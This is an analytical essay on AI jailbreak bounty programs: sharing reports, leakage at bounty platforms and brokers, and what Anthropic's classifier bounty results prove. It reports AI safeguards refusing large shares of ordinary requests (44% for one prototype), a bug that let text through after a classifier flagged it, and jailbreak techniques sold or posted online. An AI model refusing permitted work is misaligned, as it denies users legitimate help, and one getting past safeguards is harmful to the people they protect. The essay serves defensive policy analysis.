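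Anthropic has promised to notify the relevant part of the US government quickly when it finds a significant jailbreak, and to share the safeguards it builds in response so that officials can test them. It also plans to take part in a government clearinghouse for cybersecurity vulnerabilities, which an executive order established in June. An agency that received reports from several developers could see which jailbreaks work on more than one company's models, without the companies having to trust each other. But a report to the government helps competitors only if the government passes the warning on. After what happened to Fable 5, developers may also worry that a report will lead officials to restrict their models.

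### When another recipient is worth the risk

In the invented example from the first section, the flaw could do $10 million of harm, and the fix prevented an expected $900,000 of harm. If another developer is equally exposed and the transfer rate is 0.4, telling that developer about the flaw prevents an expected 0.4 × $900,000 = $360,000 of harm. But everyone who receives a jailbreak could leak it, so sharing it more widely raises q.

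Assume telling it also adds half a percentage point to the chance of misuse, at an expected cost of 0.005 × $10 million = $50,000. Testing the jailbreak costs $20,000. The fix costs users $50,000 but is needed only 40% of the time, so its expected cost is $20,000. The net gain is $360,000 − $50,000 − $20,000 − $20,000 = $270,000.

At a transfer rate of 2.5%, the same decision causes about $49,000 of net harm, and it breaks even at about 8%. Rates in the second contest ranged from 0% to 81%, so it would be a mistake to share every report with every developer or to share none.

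The leak cost in this example is probably too high if the recipients act quickly, because a leaked jailbreak does less harm once the vulnerable systems are fixed. It may be too low if the jailbreak also works on open models that nobody can fix. Confidentiality is also harder to rely on with five companies than with one, and it lowers a jailbreak's score on Anthropic's draft scale.

A sensible first step would be to find out which developers need the report. A government institute, or another tester that the developers trust, could run the jailbreak on each of the four other systems and send it only to the developers whose systems it works on. At a transfer rate of 0.4, an average of 1.6 developers would receive it instead of four. The tester would also hold the jailbreak, so this works best if it already has access to the systems and handles similar material. If the jailbreak failed on a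 system, the tester would need to try it again, since many attacks work only some of the time.

Developers could also share a defense without sharing the attack. Helm and colleagues tested a simple defense that puts an example of a harmful request and a refusal before each user's prompt. They chose the best example for each of 23 models and tried it on the others. An example worked better on models that behaved more like the one it was chosen for, and similar behavior predicted this better than having the same developer. The best examples from three well-chosen models gave at least 93% of the benefit of choosing from all 23.

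However, the 23 models also answered far fewer harmless requests. The share they answered fell from 73% to 41% or from 68% to 47%, depending on the judge. Harmful answers to new attacks fell by about as much as false refusals rose. Developers would do better to share training examples for a classifier, including enough harmless ones to teach it what not to block. Those examples could still reveal the technique if they resembled the original jailbreak too closely.

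## How paid-for jailbreaks can reach attackers

Before a sale, the finder may be the only person who knows a jailbreak. Afterward the developer's staff know it too, and perhaps a bounty platform, contractors, partner companies and government officials. Any of them could leak it. In the formula, q is the chance of misuse that this wider sharing adds.

Only the risk that the bounty adds belongs in q. If the finder would have discovered the jailbreak anyway, the bounty didn't create their knowledge of it, and paying them may even reduce the risk by giving them a reason to keep quiet. If they searched only because of the bounty, q should include the chance that they misuse the jailbreak.

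### How much leakage a purchase can bear

A purchase breaks even when the net gain is zero. Setting r·s·H − q·H − F − C to zero and dividing by H gives the break-even value of q:

q* = r·s − (F + C)/H

Suppose attackers have a 10% chance of finding and using the jailbreak anyway (r = 0.1), the fix removes half the harm (s = 0.5), and the costs F and C together equal 2% of H. Then q* = 0.05 − 0.02 = 0.03, so the purchase does net harm if it raises the chance of misuse by more than three percentage points.

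A more dangerous jailbreak raises this limit only slightly. As H grows, (F + C)/H shrinks toward zero, but q* cannot exceed r·s, which is 5% here. If r were only 0.02, q* would be negative, and the purchase would do net harm even if nothing leaked.

A 3% limit is tight when many people have access to a jailbreak. If each person has a one in 1,000 chance of passing it to someone who misuses it, the chance that at least one of them does so is about 3% with 30 people and about 26% with 300.

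The formula assumes that every leak does the full harm H, which is right for a leak before the fix. A leak after the fix can do only the harm that remains, or 1 − s of the total. Suppose the chance of a leak is 1% before the fix and 3% afterward. The table combines these chances into a single figure by giving later leaks less weight, and assumes that H is $10 million.

| Share of harm the fix removes (s) | Break-even leakage (q*) | Weighted leakage | Net gain |
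|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7% | 1.3% | $570,000 |
| 0.5 | 3% | 2.5% | $50,000 |
| 0.2 | 0% | 3.4% | −$340,000 |

A weak fix prevents less harm and leaves a leaked jailbreak more useful to attackers. Both problems also arise when the jailbreak works on a competitor's model.

A jailbreak is most dangerous before it is fixed. According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), the company can often deal with a jailbreak in 1 to 10 days by adjusting its classifiers, but an attack that exposes a basic weakness may take weeks or months to fix. Anthropic expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available at most one day in every five to ten, or up to 73 days a year.

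Anthropic considers this acceptable because it assumes that making a weapon takes dozens of answers over weeks or months, so a jailbreak that works for two days isn't much help. It is less confident about threats that need only a little guidance. In its public challenge, testers who had got the model to answer seven of the eight questions still needed at least three hours for the last one. A leaked technique may therefore require some skill to use, unless it is a single prompt of the kind OpenAI pays most for.

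### When the finder keeps or sells the technique

Developers vet testers, pay them and make them sign non-disclosure agreements, but some testers still end up with a jailbreak nobody has paid for. In the earlier example of 20 testers who each have a 10% chance of success, two succeed on average, so if the developer pays only the first, about one is left with a working jailbreak and no reward.

Someone who has a jailbreak can sell it online. IT Brew's *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares* describes research by Open Measures, a company that tracks threats across online platforms. According to this research, people find jailbreaks on 4chan, develop them together on Discord and sell them on Telegram.

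On March 31, 2026, a Russian-speaking criminal who calls himself Trim posted a free tutorial on getting past Claude's safeguards. By June 21 he was marketing a hacking tool based on it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform*. He said he had bought access to Claude from a reseller for $4. There is no sign that any of his techniques came from a bounty. He gave the techniques away and tried to make money from the tool, which suggests that a jailbreak for ordinary hacking may not sell for much by itself, though a universal biology jailbreak could be worth far more to the right buyer.

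Anthropic hires outside firms to look for black markets in jailbreaks, and says it may raise its rewards if it finds that universal jailbreaks are worth more than it pays. It thinks a sale to a weapon-maker is unlikely because the seller would have to find the jailbreak well before other testers did and sell it only to people who wouldn't report it. The weapon-maker would also have to be among those few buyers and accept the risk of being caught. A bounty makes such a sale harder, because any buyer could collect the reward by reporting the jailbreak. This argument is reasonable, but Anthropic has judged the likelihood of a sale without measuring it.

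A jailbreak may be an idea that fits in a sentence or two, so the finder can remember it without keeping a file, and a variation may still work after the fix. A software exploit, by contrast, is often code written for particular versions of a program, and it stops working on patched machines.

### What a secrecy agreement can enforce

Anthropic and OpenAI both make their biology testers sign non-disclosure agreements. Anthropic's terms cover even jailbreaks it has resolved, though the company may publish those itself.

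If a tester breaks such an agreement, the company can expel them and sue. This deters people who want to work in security under their own names, and it probably prevents a lot of carelessness, such as posting a screenshot to impress friends. It also helps protect the test questions, because if they appear online word for word, only a few people could have leaked them.

A tester's promise to keep a jailbreak secret is hard to enforce. If a similar technique appears on an anonymous forum, the tester can say that someone else had the same idea, and this may be true. Court-awarded damages wouldn't make the technique secret again, and no tester could pay for the harm from a serious attack. Holding back part of the reward until a year has passed without a leak would give testers a stronger reason to keep quiet, but it would also punish those whose jailbreak someone else rediscovered.

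The agreement also restricts honest testers more than dishonest ones. Someone willing to sell a jailbreak to criminals has already accepted some legal risk, while a careful tester who signs it may be unable to warn another developer.

### When someone gets into the stored reports

The clearest case of misuse at a bounty platform happened before developers began paying for jailbreaks. In 2022, an employee of HackerOne, the company that now runs Anthropic's program, took confidential reports of software flaws and resubmitted them to collect the rewards. TechTarget reports that the employee contacted seven of HackerOne's customers under the alias "rzlr."

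The employee had access to the reports from April 4 to June 23. HackerOne started investigating only after a customer questioned a suspicious report on June 22. According to The Stack, the report had looked like an ordinary duplicate. The employee wanted bounties and therefore sent the stolen reports back to companies that could fix the flaws. Someone who sold them to attackers would have had no reason to contact those companies and might never have been caught.

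More recently, attackers had access to the systems of Navia, which manages benefits for HackerOne's employees, between December 22, 2025 and January 15, 2026. Techzine reports that the breach affected 287 HackerOne employees but did not occur in HackerOne's own systems. It therefore did not leak flaw reports, though personal details can help a criminal impersonate an employee.

Developers' own systems are vulnerable too. In September 2026, CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* reported that researchers from Hacktron, a small firm in India, had broken into OpenAI while taking part in its bounty for security flaws. According to Rai's *OpenAI tightens AI safety rules as Claude exposes flaws in its systems*, they got in through the software behind OpenAI's community forum and reached an employee's ChatGPT account and the company's private code. They did not explore sensitive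 information, and OpenAI fixed the flaws, but a criminal with the same access could have searched for longer.

The usual protections are to limit who can open a report, record each time someone does, and delete copies that nobody needs. Deletion is harder for jailbreaks than for software flaws. A programmer can fix a bug and close the report, but an AI developer may turn one jailbreak into thousands of training examples and keep them to train the next classifier. Those examples need protection for as long as the developer keeps them.

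### When a report goes to partners or officials

Anthropic has committed to telling the US government about significant jailbreaks. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, recommends that the government go further and create a central place to receive reports of new jailbreaks (CNAS, 2026). It also recommends monthly meetings between developers, the National Security Agency and CAISI, the government's center for testing AI.

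A central office's collection of jailbreaks would be the most valuable one to steal. Officials can often decide how urgent a jailbreak is from a severity rating based on what it unlocks and how easy it is to use, without seeing the technique itself. The office could keep the full attacks on a separate system for the few people who test them.

Sharing a report with officials can also let more people read it without helping anyone improve the fix, if the officials don't explain their concern to the developer. In the dispute over Fable 5, Amazon's report led to the suspension of the model, but the government's order gave no specific details of its national security concern, according to Anthropic's statement, which Willison (2026) quotes. Criminals do not appear to have obtained Amazon's technique as a result of the episode.

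An intelligence agency has less reason to hoard a jailbreak for a hosted model than to hoard a software flaw, because the developer can block the jailbreak at any time. A friendly government may also be able to get access to the model with fewer safeguards just by asking.

### 0DIN as a buyer and a seller

Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, owns 0DIN, the bounty program whose catalog of old jailbreaks worked less and less well on successive Claude models. 0DIN buys flaws in other companies' models, so it resembles the brokers that Kannan and Telang studied more than it resembles a developer's own program. Under terms updated in October 2026, it pays $500 to $15,000 per flaw. Jailbreaks start at low to high severity, which generally means up to $5,000.

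Under 0DIN's terms, a finder can begin with a general summary, and within three business days 0DIN says whether the flaw qualifies and roughly what it would pay. If they can't agree, the finder doesn't have to reveal the technique. A finder who does submit the details must keep them confidential for two weeks while 0DIN checks them. If 0DIN buys the flaw, the finder must keep them confidential until 0DIN publishes, whereas Anthropic's rules contain no such end date.

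0DIN then tries to contact the affected developer with an overview, and the developer can choose to receive the full report. 0DIN also turns suitable reports into probes, which are automated tests that customers run on their own AI systems. Customers can get some probes before the public does.

| What 0DIN provides | Who gets it | When |
|---|---|---|
| An overview of the flaw, and the full report on request | The affected developer | After 0DIN agrees to buy the flaw |
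| Probes based on undisclosed flaws | Selected or paying customers | Before publication |
| Attack prompts and the models' responses | Paying subscribers to its threat feed | With each disclosed finding |
| A summary of the flaw and the affected model | Anyone | In a weekly public dataset |
| Full attack prompts for a small set of flaws | Anyone | After a further review |

In March 2026, 0DIN invited organizations to apply for early access to its scanner. It offered small businesses probes for the 150 oldest undisclosed flaws and larger customers probes for the 300 oldest. 0DIN says it also offered 19 undisclosed findings that month as a bonus during the scanner's launch week. Mozilla's *0DIN is open-sourcing AI security and the hard-earned knowledge behind it* puts the number of undisclosed probes in the paid enterprise edition at nearly 500.

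A probe has to send the attack to the customer's system, so 0DIN has to trust its customers with it. 0DIN said it would choose early-access customers individually and favor organizations already running AI products. Giving out the oldest flaws first also leaves developers some time to fix them. But at the one in 1,000 rate used above, giving only 30 people access would be enough to reach the break-even point in the example.

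Whether early access is worth this risk depends on who the victim would be. A company whose AI agent reads customers' email can use a probe for indirect prompt injection to protect those customers. If a jailbreak gets a model to explain how to make a weapon, warning a bank whose help chat uses the model does very little good, because the attacker can use the model somewhere else. 0DIN would do better to tell only the developers about such jailbreaks.

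0DIN also has a milder version of the incentive to leak that Kannan and Telang found for brokers. Its undisclosed probes are a better product while the public lacks them, though it doesn't need to leak anything. *0DIN.ai Threat Intel*, Product Hunt's listing for the threat feed, recommends the feed to "offensive operators" as well as defenders. In this industry, that term often means testers hired to attack a client's system, but the same material would be useful to a criminal who obtained a subscription.

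In March, 0DIN said it kept flaws confidential for 119 days and disclosed them on a 120-day timeline. Its October terms give developers up to 120 days only for flaws in applications. 0DIN publishes a flaw in a model once it decides, at its sole discretion, that the flaw no longer materially affects mainstream models. This policy keeps working jailbreaks from the public for longer, but a jailbreak that nobody manages to fix could stay in the paid collection indefinitely while more customers gain access to it.

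### Contests and visible fixes

Organizers sometimes publish attacks on purpose. The organizers of the second Gray Swan contest released only attacks that had failed on every closed model. This kind of filter protects the models tested at the time, but not untested models or future versions in which an old weakness returns. A software contest can wait for a patch before publishing an exploit, which then poses little risk to anyone who has installed the patch. People running an open model may have no comparable patch to install.

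A fix can also give outsiders clues about the jailbreak, as a software patch can about the flaw it repairs. An outsider might notice that a model has started refusing something it used to answer. A refusal reveals less than a software patch, because the developer of a hosted model doesn't release the code behind it. The fix also protects all users at once, so anyone who works out the jailbreak is too late to use it widely on that model, and the main danger is to other models.

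A developer can reduce this danger by warning other developers before it deploys the fix and by saying little in public about what changed. Saying little was hardly possible with Fable 5, because customers wanted to know why the model had disappeared and what had changed when it returned. It is unclear how often attackers learn anything useful from a jailbreak fix.

### No known leak is weak evidence

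None of the incidents at HackerOne, Navia and OpenAI appears to have given attackers a jailbreak that a developer had bought. That is mildly reassuring, but a leaked jailbreak can go unnoticed for a long time. A thief can copy it and leave the original in place, and an attacker has no reason to reveal having it. If the developer does come across it again, they may assume someone else found it independently, a mistake HackerOne's customers could easily have made in 2022.

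Suppose developers had bought 100 jailbreaks and knew of no leaks. If they could detect every leak, a true leak rate above about 3% would be unlikely, because a 3% rate would give only about a 5% chance of finding none. If they could detect only a quarter of leaks, finding none would be compatible with a rate of almost 12%. Even the 3% limit only just reaches the break-even point in the example, and developers haven't said how many jailbreaks they have bought.

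A developer could get better evidence from its own traffic. It could compare how often jailbreaks it bought, and similar ones found by a few of its staff, later appeared in the conversations of suspicious accounts. Attackers should rediscover both kinds on their own at about the same rate, so if the purchased ones appeared more often, the difference would be a rough estimate of how much the purchase process leaks. The comparison would miss attackers who used the jailbreak on another company's model.

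### Secrecy against publication

Publishing a jailbreak helps attackers who didn't already have it. If the jailbreak is easy to find, more attackers already have it, so secrecy protects very little. But publishing one that took an expert weeks to find could give beginners something they would never have discovered.

Defenders also gain from seeing attacks. Anthropic split about 16,000 prompts from an earlier round of testing into an older half and a newer half, then trained its classifier on variations of the older attacks. The success rate of the newer attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%. Attacks from the same round probably have a lot in common, so the benefit against unrelated attacks would be smaller. The training also made the classifier wrongly flag more of a set of difficult biology questions, 21.5% instead of 17.9%.

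Private sharing could give other developers this benefit with less risk. Publication mainly helps people who wouldn't be on a private list, such as small companies that build on someone else's model and researchers who haven't signed an agreement. When FAR.AI compared models, it took most of its 67 techniques from public sources. Without published attacks, FAR.AI would have found it much harder to show that some companies' models were far easier to jailbreak than others'.

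Mozilla argues that keeping its tools secret would make 0DIN slightly stronger and leave the rest of the internet weaker. It has released the scanner as open-source software with 179 community probes and six from its bounty, compared with nearly 500 undisclosed probes in the paid edition. There are good safety reasons for withholding those probes, but customers also pay for them, so outsiders can't tell how much of the secrecy is for safety.

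Suppose developers have fixed a jailbreak that could have done $10 million of harm, but 2% of that harm, or $200,000, is still possible through old copies of open models. If the details are kept private and have a 3% chance of leaking, the expected harm is $6,000. Publishing them raises that to as much as $200,000, so publication has to be worth at least $194,000 to defenders. Publishing an attack on email agents might be worth that much if 100 companies could each use the details to prevent $3,000 of harm. For a biology jailbreak that could do $1 billion of harm, the same 2% is $20 million, and the few developers who need the details can get them privately.

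Companies can also publish part of what they know. Most entries in 0DIN's weekly dataset give the type of flaw, the affected model and a summary of the risk, but only a small reviewed set includes the attack prompts (Thal, 2026, *Public Disclosures Corpus on Hugging Face and Mozilla Data Collective*). A developer could publish the same information about the jailbreaks it buys and add how long each fix took. Outsiders would still have to trust the developer's claim that the fixes worked, unless an independent tester checked them.

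## What a bounty result shows about a safeguard's strength

A developer learns something about a safeguard's strength when skilled people spend weeks failing to break it, or break it in an afternoon. The developer can use that information to decide whether to release a model, limit it to vetted customers or strengthen the safeguard first. The formula for net gain leaves out this benefit because it counts only the value of individual reports, so a program that brings in no useful reports appears to be a waste of effort.

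Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its safeguard is weak. Releasing the model with a weak safeguard would do $50 million of harm, while restricting the model would cost users $5 million in lost benefits. Without a test, the expected harm from release is 0.2 × $50 million = $10 million, which is more than the $5 million lost by restricting the model, so the developer should restrict it.

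Suppose a bounty would expose a weak safeguard 80% of the time, and the developer restricts the model only if testers succeed. The expected cost of restriction is 0.2 × 0.8 × $5 million = $0.8 million. The expected harm from a weak safeguard that the testers miss is 0.2 × 0.2 × $50 million = $2 million. The total is $2.8 million, compared with $5 million without the test, so the test is worth $2.2 million before subtracting its own costs, even if nobody fixes a jailbreak.

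If the bounty would expose a weak safeguard only 40% of the time, it is worth nothing in this example, because the developer should restrict the model whatever the testers find. Even if no tester succeeded, there would still be a 13% chance that the safeguard was weak, and releasing the model would cost an expected $6.5 million. The bounty would have to expose a weak safeguard at least 56% of the time to be useful.

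This benefit matters less in the argument for software bounties. A software firm expects its product to contain flaws, releases it anyway and patches them as they turn up. Its engineers can also read the code and test whether each part does what it should. A safety classifier learns its behavior from examples, so developers find out how well it resists attack mainly by attacking it. The results can also determine whether a company releases a model. In early 2025, Anthropic said its policy allowed it to release models with dangerous capabilities if its safeguards reduced the risks to an acceptable level.

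### The 2024 prototype test

In 2024, Anthropic ran a bounty on HackerOne to test a prototype of its Constitutional Classifiers. Sharma and colleagues report that about 800 people applied and Anthropic invited 405, based on their experience, available time and ethical judgment. Of these, 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 messages and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. Participants had two months to find a single jailbreak that would make Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it scored at least half as well as one from a model without safeguards.

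The testers sent in 113 reports, of which 85 were valid, on topic and not replaced by a later version. None answered all ten questions, though nine answered more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as an unguarded model would give, no report answered more than five, and no tester answered more than six across all their reports.

Anthropic estimated the testers' hours from usage logs. It divided time into slots, counted the slots in which each person sent a message, and set the length of a slot using 69 testers' reports of how long they had worked. The best estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The usual figure of "more than 3,000 hours" is therefore cautious, although the testers may have overstated their hours.

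The prototype was also unusable as a product because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. The test did not penalize these refusals, so a system that refused everything would have passed.

One report did seem to contain a universal jailbreak. Anthropic traced it to a bug that let up to 128 more tokens (words or parts of words) through after a classifier had flagged an answer, and didn't count the report. Excluding it is reasonable if the aim is to measure the classifiers, but an attacker could have used the bug, so the bounty arguably produced one universal jailbreak of the whole system.

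The grading had the opposite problem, because it gave high scores to many reports that hadn't really broken the safeguard. Some testers replaced dangerous terms with vaguer, harmless ones, and others got the model to write very long answers that earned points by touching on many topics. Sharma and colleagues read these answers and found many much less useful to an attacker than their scores indicated.

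### The public test of February 2025

For one week in February 2025, Anthropic let anyone attack an updated system. The table compares the two tests.

| | 2024 prototype | February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 183 active, by invitation | 339, open to the public |
| Effort | About 4,720 hours over two months | About 3,700 hours over a week |
| Questions | Ten, on four kinds of weapon | Eight, on chemical weapons |
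| Refusals | About 44% of ordinary traffic | About 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers |
| Feedback to testers | Which answers passed, then one resubmission | An automated grade for each submission |
| Total paid | $95,000, mostly for partial successes | $55,000, only to those who passed every level |
| Universal jailbreaks | None counted | One, and one borderline |

The 0.38 figure comes from Anthropic's own tests of the updated classifiers, not from the public test. The participant count may also be too low. Anthropic's chart shows 339 people passing the first level, so the count seems to leave out anyone who tried that level and failed.

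Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four entrants did in the last two days. One used what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak. Another's jailbreak was a borderline case, because it needed changes for some questions and worked on the last one only after the tester supplied parts of the answer. HackerOne says the other two used several different jailbreaks.

Anthropic points out that its test was easier than a real attack in two ways. The grader told testers immediately whether an answer was good enough, while a real attacker would have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, when it could normally have investigated suspicious accounts and updated its defenses. But a real attacker would have more than a week.

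Pay in both tests was low for skilled work, averaging about $20 an hour in 2024 and $15 an hour in 2025, and almost everyone in the 2025 test earned nothing. Anthropic didn't announce the 2025 prizes until the third day. So a bounty may find nothing because the most skilled people had better-paid work. Sharma and colleagues note that the 2024 testers could collect their reward for an answer with half the detail of an unguarded one, so they had little reason to look for a stronger attack.

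### What 3,000 hours without a success can rule out

If testers have a chance p of finding a universal jailbreak in any given hour, and each hour is independent, the chance that they find none in 3,000 hours is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that would make this chance only 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ 3,000 = 0.001

The test therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, a rate above about one success per 1,000 hours. Dividing three by the number of hours gives this approximate bound for any test without a success.

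The table uses the same method for two later bounties. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that testers spent 1,736 hours on the final version of the next-generation classifiers, which protected Claude Sonnet 4.5. ITPro's *Anthropic just launched Claude Fable 5, its first Mythos-class AI model* quotes Anthropic as saying that an external bounty before the launch "produced no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours of testing."

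| Test | Hours | Universal jailbreaks | 95% upper bound per 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 prototype | 3,000 (cautious figure) | 0 | 1.0 |
| February 2025 | 3,700 | 1 | 1.3 |
| Next-generation classifiers | 1,736 | 0 | 1.7 |
| Fable 5, before launch | 1,000 | 0 | 3.0 |

The newest system has the weakest bound because its bounty was the shortest. That system may well be the strongest of the four, but the hours alone don't show that.

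Finding nothing in 3,000 hours also doesn't show that the prototype was stronger than the system Anthropic tested in February 2025. At the rate measured in February, one success per 3,700 hours, testers would have a 44% chance of finding nothing in that time. The prototype's 44% refusal rate may have added a lot of protection or very little.

Even taken at face value, an upper bound of one universal jailbreak per 1,000 hours isn't very reassuring. If the true rate were that high, five people working full time for ten weeks would have an 86% chance of finding one. That would be far too much work for someone acting on impulse, but a well-funded group could manage it.

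### Why the hours are not independent

The bound counts a beginner's hour the same as an expert's. Suppose only ten of the 183 testers had any real chance of success, and that they worked 200 of the 3,000 hours. For people with their skill, the test rules out only success rates above 15 per 1,000 hours, or about one every 67 hours.

Testers also learn as they go, so someone's hundredth hour may be much more productive than their first. The 2024 testers averaged 16 to 26 hours each, depending on which estimate of the total is right. Cunningham and colleagues report that testers in a later bounty found four universal jailbreaks for a system of the same design, after a self-reported average of 27 hours each. The one universal jailbreak found for that system's first replacement took 100 hours. If a jailbreak takes one person 100 hours to develop, 183 people who each give up after 26 hours won't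 find it, even though their combined hours far exceed 100. A few of the 2024 testers probably worked far longer than the average, but the total doesn't show how many.

Testers also repeat some of each other's work. If half of the 3,000 hours went into ideas that another tester had already tried, the test amounts to 1,500 hours of distinct work, and the bound doubles to two per 1,000 hours. Secrecy agreements make repetition more likely because testers can't tell each other what they have tried, while attackers on public forums can build on each other's work.

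A result also applies only to the system that people attacked. After the 2024 test, Anthropic built a version that covered the same dangers and refused only about 1.74% of ordinary traffic. Sharma and colleagues ran a sample of the testers' prompts against it, and even fewer succeeded than against the prototype. But the testers had written those prompts to beat the prototype, and nobody had yet studied the new version. Fable 5's classifiers have changed at least twice since its bounty.

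The next-generation classifiers provide the clearest evidence that these problems matter. Participants in the bounty for the two-stage version found no universal jailbreak, but Cunningham and colleagues say in a footnote that experts outside the program found some. Similarly, Timm and colleagues couldn't break GPT-5.6, but the UK AI Security Institute could.

A developer could measure how good its testers are by giving some of them a version with a planted weakness and counting how many find it. This would help to estimate the 80% or 40% in the earlier example. The 2024 bug was an accidental version of this experiment. At least one tester found a hole that Anthropic didn't know about, which suggests that the search was serious.

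### How narrow jailbreaks survive a clean result

A test for universal jailbreaks can miss a lot of leakage. Suppose an attack has an independent 70% chance of working on each of ten questions. It will get answers to seven on average, but to all ten less than 3% of the time, so a developer could truthfully report that the attack wasn't universal.

Concentrating on universal jailbreaks still makes sense for attacks that require many detailed answers. In a simple model by Sharma and colleagues, an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step of a process. If the attacker needs detailed answers at all ten steps, the chance of success is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. The real chance would be higher, because attackers can fill gaps from other sources or combine several jailbreaks. This reasoning does not apply to a cyberattack that needs only one answer.

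For Fable 5, Anthropic separates harmful narrow jailbreaks from minor ones, which only get the model to do something the classifiers block as a precaution. The company said at launch that it expected people to find narrow jailbreaks, so Amazon's report three days later didn't contradict the bounty result. Anthropic categorized the jailbreaks reported by the end of June as minor.

Anthropic has also used a live bounty to test agents against indirect prompt injection. In that setting, how often an attack works matters more than its universality, because a single hijacked agent can do all the harm the attacker wants.

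### The developer sets the exam

A developer that runs its own bounty chooses the system, the questions, the judge and the announcement, and each choice can make a safeguard look stronger than it is. Testers in 2024 broke through on the easiest question in more than 30 reports and on the hardest in only four, so a developer could get very different results by changing the mix of questions. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026), which compared six automated judges with human ratings on two sets of answers, concluded that the choice of judge was also an important source of variation in measured success.

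Selective publication can be more misleading than any of these. If testers find one universal jailbreak per 1,000 hours on average, a single 1,000-hour test has a 37% chance of finding none. If the developer runs five such tests, there is a 90% chance that at least one finds none, and the developer could publish only that test.

There is no evidence that Anthropic has done this. It published the 2025 defeat, the 44% refusal rate and the footnote about outside experts, none of which helped its case. But its shorter accounts leave things out. In its web summary of the next-generation classifiers, Anthropic says that testers found one universal jailbreak for the first generation, presumably the one from February 2025. The full paper reports the four from the later bounty. When Fable 5 came out, CyberScoop noted that Anthropic had said testers found no universal jailbreaks, but not whether they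 had found partial ones.

The wording can also change between models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 calls breaking its cyber safeguards "extremely difficult (though not impossible)." In the card for Fable 5.1, released in September, Anthropic says it has found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak, which doesn't rule out a universal one. If the company is using its draft severity scale, a universal jailbreak that a trusted tester keeps secret scores zero for discoverability and might not be rated critical.

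Outside evaluators can check some of this. According to Anthropic's statement of June 12, published by IT-Online, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and several private organizations helped test Fable 5 for thousands of hours in total, and none found a universal jailbreak. The UK institute had previously found one in every system it tested. Anthropic says US government testers also found the safeguards strong, both before and after it added the new classifier.

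These checks are much stronger evidence than the developer's own claims, but here the developer reported them. Evaluators may also depend on the developer for access or need its permission to publish. FAR.AI's comparison is more independent because its researchers chose the attacks and published the results for four companies' models, including the two they couldn't break. However, Cunningham and colleagues thank FAR.AI for testing versions of Anthropic's system, so FAR.AI has some connection to the company.

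### What a program has to publish

For a bounty result to count as evidence of a safeguard's strength, outsiders need to know:

- which version people attacked, how many harmless requests it refused, and whether it changed during the test or before release;
- how many questions a jailbreak had to answer and in how much detail, with proof that the developer set this standard in advance;
- how often the judge disagreed with human experts;
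- how many people took part, how experienced they were, and how many hours the most persistent ones worked;
- what they could earn, what feedback they got, and whether the developer closed accounts;
- how many reports fell just short, and which ones the developer excluded and why;
- how many other tests the developer ran on the same safeguard, including those that went badly.

None of this requires the developer to release a jailbreak or a test question. An outside expert can review the questions privately and confirm that they are hard enough. The paper on the 2024 test covers most of the list, but a statement that testers found no universal jailbreak in 1,000 hours covers very little of it.

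The developer should also say beforehand what it will do with the result. If it would release the model whether testers found one universal jailbreak or five, the bounty may still help it fix them, but it won't affect the decision to release. For example, the developer could commit to delaying the release if testers find a universal jailbreak in under 100 hours, and have an outside evaluator track the time.
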